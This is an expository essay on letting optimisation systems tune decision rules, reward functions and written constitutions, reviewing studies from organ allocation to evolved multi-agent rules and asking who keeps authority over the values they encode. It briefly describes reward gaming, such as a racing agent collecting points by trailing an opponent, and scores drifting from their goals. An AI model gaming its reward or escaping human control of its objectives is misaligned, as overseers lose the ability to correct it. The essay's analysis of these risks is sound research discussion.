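# Letting optimisation systems refine decision criteria, and who controls the values they encode

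## What is tuned, and by what standard

Public bodies and companies make many decisions by rule. In the United States, a points formula ranks patients waiting for a donor lung. Employment offices choose jobseekers for extra help by their predicted risk of staying out of work. Developers of artificial intelligence train their systems on numerical rewards or on a constitution, a set of written principles for the system to follow. Someone has to decide which factors count in each rule, how heavily they count, and how the rule is worded. Optimisation systems, programs that try many versions of a rule and keep the one that does best on some measure, now do part of this work. The dispute is about how much of it to give them and who controls the values in the rule afterwards.

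*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from MIT and the United Network for Organ Sharing, which then ran the national transplant network, helped choose the weights in the lung formula. The formula gives each candidate points for six attributes, including medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the donor hospital, and adds up the weighted points. The team built a dashboard where users entered the outcomes they wanted, and an algorithm returned the weights. In one demonstration, the user asked for as few deaths as possible, a median transport distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for young children no lower than before. The resulting weights cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. A policy from this project took effect nationwide on March 9, 2023.

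The *rule* is the set of decision criteria being tuned, including their weights, thresholds or wording. The *score* is the standard for comparing candidate rules; the literature also calls it fitness, an objective, or a utility or welfare function. The *tuner* is the optimisation system that proposes rules, tests them and selects among them. In the lung project, the formula was the rule, the user's targets made up the score, and the algorithm was the tuner. Some scores come with hard constraints, which no candidate rule may break however well it scores. The limit of 200 nautical miles was softer, because when no weights could meet every target, the algorithm looked for those that missed by the least.

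### Two levels of choice

Write θ for the adjustable parts of a rule, such as its weights. A rule with parameters θ produces decisions, the decisions have outcomes, and J(θ) is the score that those outcomes earn on average. The tuner looks for

θ* = arg max J(θ),

the setting with the highest expected score. Decisions about people happen on the lower level, where the rule applies. Comparisons between rules happen on the upper level, and a patient who reads the formula will find no mention of J in it.

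*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives the same structure for programmes that hand out a scarce resource. The optimal policy maximises average utility, given a utility function, a population with its data, and a cap on how many people the programme can serve. A planner has to choose all of these before the optimisation starts. For example, a programme for jobseekers might use a utility function that counts one point for each recipient who would otherwise become long-term unemployed. That choice almost completely determines the best rule, which is to estimate each person's risk, rank people by it, and go down the list until the places run out. A utility function that counted how much the help shortens unemployment could produce a different list, since the people at highest risk may not be those who benefit most from it.

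### Two patients, one treatment

Suppose two patients compete for one treatment, and a hospital ranks them by

w × urgency + (1 − w) × benefit,

with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient A has urgency 0.9 and benefit 0.3. Patient B has urgency 0.4 and benefit 0.9. A's total is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.9 − 0.5w, so A comes first when 1.1w exceeds 0.6, that is, when w exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. At w = 0.5, B leads by 0.65 to 0.60. At w = 0.6, A leads by 0.66 to 0.60. A committee that argues over w is arguing, whether it says so or not, about how much being very ill should count against having much to gain.

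The committee now gives w to a tuner and sets it to maximise years of life gained. Suppose the treatment would add two years to A's life and nine to B's. B gets the treatment if w is below 6/11 and A gets it if w is above, so the tuner returns a value below 6/11. If the committee had instead asked for the fewest deaths in the coming month, and A was the one likely to die, the tuner would have returned a value above 6/11 and A would have been treated. The choice of score therefore decides which patient is treated, and whoever wrote "years of life gained" may have made that decision without thinking of anyone like A. With thousands of patients in the data, the tuner would return a precise figure, perhaps 0.41, which would look like a medical finding but would only show which weight best serves that score.

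Heart transplant allocation is a real counterpart. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) scores a policy by the life years its transplants add, calculated as predicted survival with the new heart minus predicted survival on the waiting list. In a simulation of January 2019, a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest difference gained 1,317 life years, against 932 for the existing American policy, which sorts patients largely by urgency. Results for February and March were similar. The predictions behind these totals are weak. The model of survival after transplant scores 0.600 on an index where 0.5 is random guessing. The comparison also judges the existing policy by a standard it was not designed for, since the researchers acknowledge that it aims more at preventing deaths on the waiting list.

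In a footnote to the same paper, Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that one could favour critically ill patients by multiplying waiting-list survival by a factor W of 1 or more before subtracting it from survival with a transplant. Suppose one patient would live one year without a transplant and six with it, and another would live four without and ten with. At W = 1 the second patient wins, by six years to five. At W = 2 the first wins, by four to two, and the order flips at W = 4/3. W plays the same role in the objective that w played in the hospital's formula, so the old argument about how to set the weight returns, and simulation cannot settle it. Anagnostides and colleagues write that they do not believe there is a "definite objective" for allocating hearts. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes the point more generally, arguing that choosing between total utility, equality and protection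 of the worst-off is a normative act because they answer different questions.

### How a tuner searches

A program can tune a single weight by trying a hundred values and keeping the best. With six weights and a slow simulation for every trial, this takes a lot of computation, and a written principle has no numerical values to try. Much of the work on tuning therefore uses evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, often together.

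Evolutionary search starts from a pool of candidate rules. The program scores each one, discards the weak ones, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors (mutation) or blends of two survivors (crossover), and repeats the process. If the candidates were twenty random values of w, the pool would cluster around the best-scoring value within a few rounds. The method needs only each candidate's score, and the trials can run in parallel. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it for these reasons. However, the method requires many trials and doesn't explain why the surviving rule scored well.

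Reinforcement learning changes the behaviour of a single agent. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number computed by a *reward function*. Learning adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions in each situation, to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested optimisation, reprints Andrej Karpathy's account of a very simple version for the video game Pong. The agent plays 100 games of about 200 moves each and wins 12. The program makes all 2,400 moves from the won games more likely and all the moves from the lost games less likely, then repeats the process. This also makes good moves in lost games less likely, but the errors average out over thousands of games.

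Reward functions are also rules with weights, and people have mostly set those weights by hand. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, collects examples. For Dota, OpenAI's researchers added up several signals from the game, weighting them by their own view of what mattered and adjusting the weights in light of results. Sony's racing agent, when rewarded only for progress along the track, learned to sit behind a fast opponent and collect points without risking a crash, so the team added a reward for overtaking. Mathewson expects rewards to keep coming from people, who still judge whether the resulting behaviour is good. A tuner can take over the trial and error of adjusting rewards, which puts one optimisation inside another.

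*From Data to Rewards* (2025) traces nested optimisation to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a leader choosing first and a follower responding. In machine learning, the inner loop trains an agent under a fixed reward function, and the outer loop compares reward functions by how well the trained agents do. The argument for putting a slow outer loop around a fast inner one is that they receive different kinds of feedback. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a firm whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. That feedback is reliable, but it provides only one bit of information about millions of decisions. Internal measures such as daily users arrive quickly and in detail, but they can mislead. A firm that makes decisions using internal measures, but still closes if it goes bankrupt, gets some of the advantages of both.

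Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained thirty agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game. In the inner loop, agents learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag, while an evolutionary outer loop altered those rewards and replaced losing agents with mutated copies of better ones. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Agents with hand-set rewards levelled off below strong human players, and agents with evolved rewards went well past that level. The result does not carry over directly to hospitals. The game records who won, so the outer loop can safely use wins to correct the inner one. In a hospital, a measure such as "years of life gained" stands in for something larger, and it can stop tracking that larger goal when a system optimises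 hard for it (the Goodhart effect).

### Three degrees of delegation

People delegate the least when they let a system tune only the parameters of a given rule. The lung committee decided which six attributes would count, and the algorithm proposed a weight for each.

A tuner may also be allowed to change the form of the rule. In the hospital example, it could add a third term for distance, or a clause that nobody with urgency above 0.85 may rank behind anybody below it. It could also add age, if that raised the score. This gives the tuner more power than it may seem to, because the list of factors determines what the hospital may hold against a patient. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, a language model proposes the structure of the reward function and a numerical method fits its parameters. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves both jobs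 to language models, which write reward functions for simulated robots as program code. Each round produces 16 candidates, including deliberately novel ones, cautious repairs and crosses between earlier successes, and a pool keeps the best five. On a scale where the benchmark designers' handwritten rewards count as 1 and a bare signal for success as 0, the method averaged 2.49 over six tasks. People had still fixed the score, such as forward speed for a walking robot, and the candidates could not change it.

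Finally, the score itself can be partly handed over to an algorithm. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should say what they want an allocation system to achieve and leave the means to optimisation. Participants compared pairs of overall results that differed in measures such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm had inferred how much weight each participant put on each goal. The researchers combined the participants' preferences into one score and optimised a policy for it. By that score, the current American policy achieves 0.66 of what perfect hindsight would allow, and the optimised policy achieves 0.95. These figures measure how well each policy serves the inferred score,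 not whether the score is a good one. Participants supplied the preferences, but the researchers decided which goals to ask about, that the score should be a weighted sum, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagreed.

Fully delegating the criteria to a system would mean letting it also decide what counts as a good outcome. It would then need a further standard for choosing between measures of a good outcome, and that standard would either be supplied by people or be a by-product of how they built the system.

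### Who may change the rule

*Tuning authority* is the power to change the rule or the score without anyone else's consent. A tuner that only recommends changes does not have it. In the lung case, the algorithm proposed weights, the committee picked among them, and the transplant network's board approved the result. The board has since used its authority to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% by emergency action, according to the US Health Resources and Services Administration's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

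Authority can also shift without a vote. The lung committee chose its original 10% because the team's analysis showed a bend in the curve there. Less weight lengthened journeys and saved few extra lives, while more weight quickly increased deaths. Relying on that advice was sensible. But the tuner could run again every year, with the committee accepting its weights every time. Members who could have argued for other weights would retire. Somebody might propose letting small updates take effect between meetings to save time, and the definition of "small" might later grow. The committee would still decide on paper, but it would no longer have the knowledge or the habit to refuse. There is a related pressure in research on automated reward design, where Chang and colleagues treat the human feedback used in an earlier method as a drawback and aim for "fully autonomous reward design". That is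 probably harmless for a walking robot. Removing human feedback is just as attractive when the rule ranks patients, and people can do it without thinking of it as a transfer of power. Meaningful human control therefore takes more than final approval. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and people who understand it must answer for its conduct.

There are four positions on how much people should hand over to an optimisation system. In the first, people fix the score and the system searches for the rules, including rules people would not have thought of. In the second, people's votes are the score, so the system searches for the rule that wins the most support. The third also hands over the choice of ends through indirect normativity, in which people specify a procedure for finding out what to value instead of specifying the values. The fourth rejects this and holds that people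 should choose the ends themselves, however much help they accept with the means.

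## The case for letting search find the rules

People who know what they want can still write a poor rule for getting it. They leave terms vague, set weights by feel, and tend to write the goal itself into the rule because that seems obvious. Supporters of search think an optimisation system can find better rules because it can try far more of them than a committee could. This is easiest to test in reinforcement learning, where researchers can run the same simulated agent under thousands of reward functions and measure what it achieves.

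### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Engineers usually reward an agent for the thing they want it to do. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. The designer's goal appears as a fitness function F, which gives one number to an agent's whole life, such as the amount of food it ate. The agent itself learns only from the reward function r. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from the following year, defined the optimal reward for a given agent as

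r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in some environment, and E is the average over environments and chance events. Here r is the rule and F is the score. If F counts meals, a designer could simply pay the agent one point per meal. That goal-based reward is among the candidates, so the best reward can never do worse than it. The experiments were there to find out whether it does better.

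In the 2009 paper, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises only when it has just eaten, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best goal-based reward included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. With much larger penalties, agents drank a great deal and ate too little. A designer might think to penalise thirst, but would be unlikely to guess the best size for the penalty.

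A second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey escapes. An open box closes after ten steps on average, which is longer than it takes to walk to the other box, so the best plan is to alternate between them. Agents with the goal-based reward tended to loiter beside one box until it closed. In a search of 54,000 reward functions, the best one also gave a small reward for opening boxes, and agents that learned from it ran between the two. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The agent with the best reward spent that time playing with the boxes and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but did not stop to eat.

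The largest gap came from a foraging task. Three dead-end corridors each have a spot where a worm may appear, and the agent, drawn as a bird, can see the worm only when standing on it. After each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model it has learned, but the model ignores everything before the current moment, so it predicts food where the agent found food earlier. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

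r = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action from this square. The second term pays for doing something it has not done lately. The best weights were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. An action last taken 20 steps ago therefore earns 0.989 × 0.95, or 0.94, which is more than six times the payment for having eaten. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate 61. Agents rewarded only for eating, which was the designer's actual goal, ate one.

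Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' limitations. An agent with a long enough life, a full view of its surroundings and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy would do well with the plain goal as its reward. The box agents did not live long enough to learn the best policy, and the foraging agent could not see or remember what it needed. A good reward makes up for these limitations. The paper quotes a parallel argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that someone who fully understood the world would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants, but anyone else does better by caring about food and sex as well.

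This serious argument for search applies beyond simulated birds. Caseworkers and software agents also have limited time and information, and a rule that allows for those limits can serve a goal better than a rule that restates it. But the best reward is fitted to one kind of agent, so an agent with better eyesight might need a different one. It is also hard to infer the rule's purpose from the rule itself. Someone who saw only the weights 0.147 and 0.989 would conclude that the designer wanted an explorer and cared little about food. They would need to know the score the search used to check whether the rule is a good one.

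### Rewards written by language models

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every option on a list. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming, which evolves small programs by mutation and selection. On the same food-and-water task, the evolved programs beat the best reward from the exhaustive search, partly because they could use values that fell between the entries on the list. Adding random variables with no bearing on the task slowed the genetic search only a little. These were early results on a deliberately small problem. Later researchers used evolution to tune the weights of hand-designed rewards for simulated robots.

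Language models changed the method because they can write a reward function as program code from a description of the task. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main steps. Text2Reward wrote such code with people in the loop, Eureka added evolutionary search to refine it automatically, and REvolve brought human feedback into that search. According to the paper, these methods treat a complex task as one piece, which makes the reward code complicated and the search long. The paper proposes splitting the task into short stages instead.

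Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, use a formula with the same form as the one from 2010, which is to find the reward whose trained policy does best on a fixed measure of the task. They gave a language-model agent the full record of earlier attempts, including scores, training curves and error messages, and let it decide what to read and which rewards to try next. On ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks and pouring from a kettle, the rewards it found led to an average success rate of 0.918. Five earlier search methods, also limited to 128 candidate rewards per task, reached between 0.640 and 0.792. When success was the only reward, the rate was 0.014, because a hand that moves at random almost never succeeds, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Agents in the Capture the Flag study that were rewarded only for winning had failed in the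 same way.

The figure of 0.014 shows that the bare goal makes a bad reward, but not that people write bad ones, since an experienced engineer would not have used the bare goal either. The R²E result, in which evolved rewards beat the benchmark designers' own, is better evidence about human-written rewards. Li and colleagues caution that their method gained almost nothing with a weaker language model. They also caution that because the agent reads only text, it can miss failures that a person would see at once, such as a high score reached through unnatural movements. The agent can rewrite the reward as often as it likes, but the program that trains and scores each candidate runs outside the agent's environment, and the agent cannot change that program's records.

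Other projects extend the search to more parts of the learning system. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robots that move through crowds. It starts from a simplified reward taken from an earlier system and keeps every candidate as readable code. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches jointly for the reward and the information the agent receives about its surroundings. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves the update rule, which sets how an agent changes its behaviour after experience.

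The most ambitious result on update rules uses a neural network instead of readable code. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) still called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts of the field. Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind reported a machine-discovered rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. On the project's web page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that the network replaces the usual equations. Many agents learn with its help, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the network to improve their results. A version developed on Atari games also trained agents in games it had not been developed on, and outperformed many rules designed by people. It also learned to make predictions that nobody had specified, some of which anticipated large rewards.

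DiscoRL is good evidence that search can find things people had not thought of. It is also the hardest of these rules to inspect, because it consists of a network's numerical parameters rather than readable equations. It is less clear how much credit the particular search method deserves. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a "severe lack of comparison" between the ways of discovering such algorithms.

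### How inventive the search is

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), suggests that most of the gain from search comes from gradual refinement, though supporters often stress its ability to find rules that no human would have written. The researchers had 15 language models run the same evolutionary search on eight tasks, from planning routes to improving the instructions given to another model, and examined 72,000 candidate solutions. The successful models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to solutions that already worked. Weaker models jumped between distant ideas, occasionally made a large improvement, and then got stuck. How often a model improved on its best solution so far explained about twice as much of the difference in results as its unaided skill at the task, and the novelty of its proposals explained almost none of it.

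The models in this study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were already old when it appeared, and newer ones may search differently. If the finding holds, the case for search becomes more modest but more believable. A program can make and test hundreds of small corrections in a day, while a committee might revise its formula twice in ten years, so the program can find a better formula without exceptional insight.

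The same methods work on rules written in ordinary language, since a language model can edit a sentence as easily as a line of code. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve a list of good and bad strategies for changing a prompt so that a model behaves in a chosen way. They call this list a constitution, which is an unusual use of the word. With the list, their system reached its goal 1.86 times as often, on average, as methods without one. The goals included keeping answers to a set length, making an image generator depart from its instructions, and making mathematical problems harder for a model to solve. The search worked for all of these because it needs only an automatic rater that marks each result as wanted or unwanted, so its success is not evidence that the goal was good.

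### A constitution evolved for six agents

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used evolutionary search to find principles of conduct. Written principles such as "be helpful, harmless and honest" come from work on single assistants that talk to one user. Kumar and colleagues argue that such principles are too vague for groups of agents that must share work and compete, and that search can find better ones. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper in its 2026 programme.

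Six agents, all run by the language model GPT-OSS-120B, live on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three belong to a team that needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter. The other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the ones around it, and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something to another agent, rest, steal or attack. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least. An agent can therefore stay alive by contributing more or by making sure another agent contributes less.

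The score for a run is

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with negative totals counted as zero. Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. The search began from a constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. Three separate populations of ten constitutions evolved side by side for 30 iterations. In each round a language model received a constitution with its results and rewrote it, and two simulated games gave the new version its score. Every five iterations the best fifth of each population moved to the next one, so that a useful rule could spread.

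The first iteration already removed the conflict and scored 0.104. By iteration 11 the search had passed the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution, and by iteration 18 it had passed one that Claude 4.5 Opus, a model from Anthropic, had written in a single attempt. The best version appeared at iteration 23. Kumar and colleagues give these averages over ten games for each constitution, with the share of turns spent on messages and gifts in the last column:

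| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. Under the first, an agent must immediately deposit anything it carries that its team needs. Lower-priority rules require agents to head for whatever the team lacks most, to announce a find only if a square holds at least two needed resources, and to avoid aggression.

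The agents' printed reasoning traces show why the first rule helped. One agent under the human-written constitution had wood in hand, recalled that it should be honest, and used its turn to tell the others where it had found the wood. Under the evolved rules, it would have deposited the wood. Claude's constitution had the same weakness, since its rules included sharing information and coordinating by message. Both constitutions reflected the sensible belief that groups do better when they talk, but in this game every message used up a turn, and agents that all followed the same strict rules could predict each other without talking. This is very direct evidence that search can correct a plausible human assumption.

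Chance played some part in the result. Kumar and colleagues also ran the search three times with a single population, and the best scores from each run were 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The last run got stuck on constitutions under which agents talked constantly. Two runs with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. These scores favour using several populations, but the advantage is uncertain because there were so few runs and the best single-population run beat one of the three-population runs.

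### What the score left out

The Overseer removes four of the six agents in every game, whatever the constitution. At most two can survive, so survival adds at most 0.1 (0.3 × 1/3) to a score, and all three of the more peaceful constitutions receive that maximum. Kumar and colleagues describe the survival term as protection for the worst-off, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, but no constitution could have protected them because the rules of the game require the weakest contributor to die. Apart from a deduction of 0.018 for the conflict under Claude's constitution, these three scores differ only in productivity.

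The score does not measure honesty, and none of the seven evolved rules mentions it. The adversarial constitution the search started from had no honesty rule to remove, and adding one would have raised the score only if truthful messages sped up the building work. The agents also sent almost no messages, so they had little opportunity to lie, and the experiment cannot show whether agents under the evolved rules would be truthful when it mattered.

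Harm did count towards the score, through the conflict term, but the two constitutions treat it differently. The human-written one forbids agents ever to harm others. The evolved one forbids attack and theft "unless directly attacked in the same turn", and places this rule last, with the explanation that "Minimizing conflict protects score." The exception is defensible. Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 that tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation in repeated games, partly through its readiness to retaliate. Kumar and colleagues name tit-for-tat as a baseline for future work. However, no agent attacked anyone in the ten games under the evolved rules, so it is unknown how the exception would work among aggressive neighbours. And because the prohibition rests on the score, it gives agents no reason to hold back if violence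 raises the score.

How much the omissions matter depends on what people would have wanted to count. Suppose they valued social contact and added w times the share of social actions to the score. (This calculation is this author's, not Kumar and colleagues'.) The human-written constitution would then score 0.249 + 0.622w and the evolved one 0.556 + 0.009w. These are equal at w ≈ 0.50. Claude's constitution, at 0.332 + 0.547w, matches the evolved one at w ≈ 0.42. An appendix to the paper breaks behaviour down by turn and gives a social share of only 42% to 45% for the human-written constitution, which would then need a weight of about 0.73 to match the evolved one.

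A weight of 0.5 would make talking as important as building, which few people would want in this game, where many of the messages were useless. In a care home or a school, contact between people might be much of the purpose, so the balance could be quite different. The calculation also understates the effect of changing the score, because it only rescores existing constitutions. If the score had included contact from the start, the search would have produced different rules.

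Kumar and colleagues did test whether their result depended on the weights. They tried 27 combinations, and each time the evolved constitution came first, the human-written one second and the adversarial one last. The test could not have come out any other way. The evolved and human-written constitutions have the same survival and the same conflict, so with a weight α on productivity the gap between them is

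α × (0.912 − 0.298) = 0.614α,

which is positive for every positive α. The adversarial constitution is worse than the human-written one on all three measures, so no positive weights could lift it either. What might have changed the order was a fourth term for something the score ignored, and none of the 27 combinations had one.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

Much of the paper's argument rests on the comparison with Claude. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude had "explicit knowledge of the objective" and still reached only 0.332, and they conclude that a single attempt by a capable model cannot match evolution. The prompt they print does not support this. It describes the grid, the teams, the actions and the Overseer, but contains neither the objective's formula nor its weights. They told Claude that the game has no explicit winner and that the projects may or may not be completed,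 then asked for four to six rules to guide behaviour. They also told it that an agent can carry one resource at a time, while the paper's description of the environment allows unlimited carrying.

The model that rewrote constitutions during the search had much better information. Its prompt included the current score, productivity and conflict rate, along with a question about whether agents were wasting turns. So the evolved constitution had two advantages over Claude's, because its writer knew what counted and had repeated chances to improve it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A fairer test would give Claude the formula and let it revise its rules after seeing some games. The human-written constitution was at an even greater disadvantage, because it was adapted from general principles for assistants and nobody revised it in light of the results. A person who had watched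 a few games and seen agents chatting while loaded with wood might well have written "deposit first" too.

The productivity figures also conflict with the paper's published rules. With one agent removed every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. According to the paper's appendix, one turn of gathering yields one unit, and the two projects need 300 units. Even if the agents spent every turn gathering, they could collect at most 180 units, or 60% of the total, so the evolved constitution's 91% is impossible under those rules. Perhaps the program that ran the games used different quantities from the paper's. The ranking of the constitutions may well stay the same after a correction, but the size of the gaps is unreliable until someone has checked the figures against the code.

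### The answer from readability

Kumar and colleagues answer worries about what the search may have left out by noting that their rules are in plain English, so people can read them, see how agents will behave and change whatever they dislike. The lay summary on the conference's page for *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* calls this "a critical property for trustworthy AI governance". It is an advantage over a rule like DiscoRL, which is encoded in the parameters of a neural network. Anyone can read the seven rules in a minute and notice that honesty is missing, but nobody could find a comparable gap by looking at those parameters.

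Reading works best, though, when the reader has something to compare the text with. The missing honesty rule stands out because the human-written constitution had one. The absence of a value that neither constitution mentioned would be much harder to notice. Changing the text is also only a temporary fix if the search continues. Suppose an editor adds a rule that agents must tell the truth. The rule adds nothing to S, so a later rewrite can drop it without lowering the score, and if it takes up even a few turns, versions without it will score higher. To keep the rule, people would have to include honesty in the score or make it a hard constraint, and they would need the authority to do so.

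## The case for optimising what people vote for

To add a missing value to a score, someone has to notice that it is missing and decide how much it should weigh. Supporters of the second position think the designers should not make that decision. They would let people live under a rule for a while, ask whether they want to keep it, and use the answers as the score, so that nobody has to write down how much equality matters compared with productivity.

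Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, tested this idea in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They start from the fact that people, including political scientists and economists, disagree about which arrangements are fairest or most efficient. A researcher who picks an objective is therefore taking a side, and AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. Democracies already use votes to settle such disagreements, so the team made votes the objective and called the method Democratic AI. Participants voted on rules they had just played under for real money, whereas those in the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues had compared summaries of possible results.

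### The investment game

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player, chosen at random, receives 10 coins every round. The other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group, and their amount stays the same throughout.

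Three rules from political philosophy served as rivals to the machine's. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule, which the team trace to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, holds people responsible for what they do but not for what they started with. It pays a player who contributes c out of an endowment of e

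y = 1.6 × C × (c/e) / P,

where C is the total contribution and P is the sum of the four players' fractions c/e.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player gives 5 coins and the others give both of theirs, so 11 coins grow to 17.6. The players have given 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, and these fractions add up to 3.5. The liberal egalitarian rule therefore pays the rich player 17.6 × 0.5/3.5, or about 2.5, and each poor player about 5.0.

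| Rule | Payout to rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player's total, with coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The rich player could have had 10 coins by giving nothing, so they gain from contributing only under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, they end with 7.5 coins after giving half and 6.4 after giving everything. But if the rich player gives nothing, each poor player gets only 3.2 coins, the same as under the libertarian rule. In a first experiment with 756 people, rich players' contributions rose over time under the libertarian rule, fell under the strict egalitarian rule and stayed flat under the liberal egalitarian rule. To be popular, a rule has to share the rich player's money without discouraging them from contributing.

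### Training a rule to win votes

The tuner needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues built "virtual players". They recorded thousands of people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far. The networks copied human habits, including unprofitable ones.

The virtual players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, which is what the rule paid them divided by their endowment. If R_A and R_B are a player's relative payouts under rules A and B, each summed over ten rounds, the chance that the player votes for A is

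p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))).

Over ten rounds like the one above, each poor player's R is about 25 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 16 under the libertarian one. For the rich player, R is about 2.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 8 under the libertarian one. The formula makes it almost certain that the three poor players vote for the liberal egalitarian rule and the rich player votes for the libertarian one.

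Another neural network, the designer, then learned the redistribution rule. It received the endowments and contributions for the current round and set each player's share of the fund. In each of 10,000 training steps, it ran 512 simulated games, paired them with 512 games under a rival rule, and adjusted its shares to win more expected votes. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many blends of the three philosophies.

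Finally, the team stopped training the rule and tested it on new people. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under each of two rules, and voted for one of them. A lottery then chose the rule for a last paid block, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes. The researchers could add the new data to their models and train again, and they repeated this cycle more than once.

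### How people voted

The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the two most unequal conditions combined, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which Koster and colleagues describe as no reliable difference. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the votes for every condition. The last column covers a version of the rule trained without human data.

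| Coins for each of the other three players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against version without human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |

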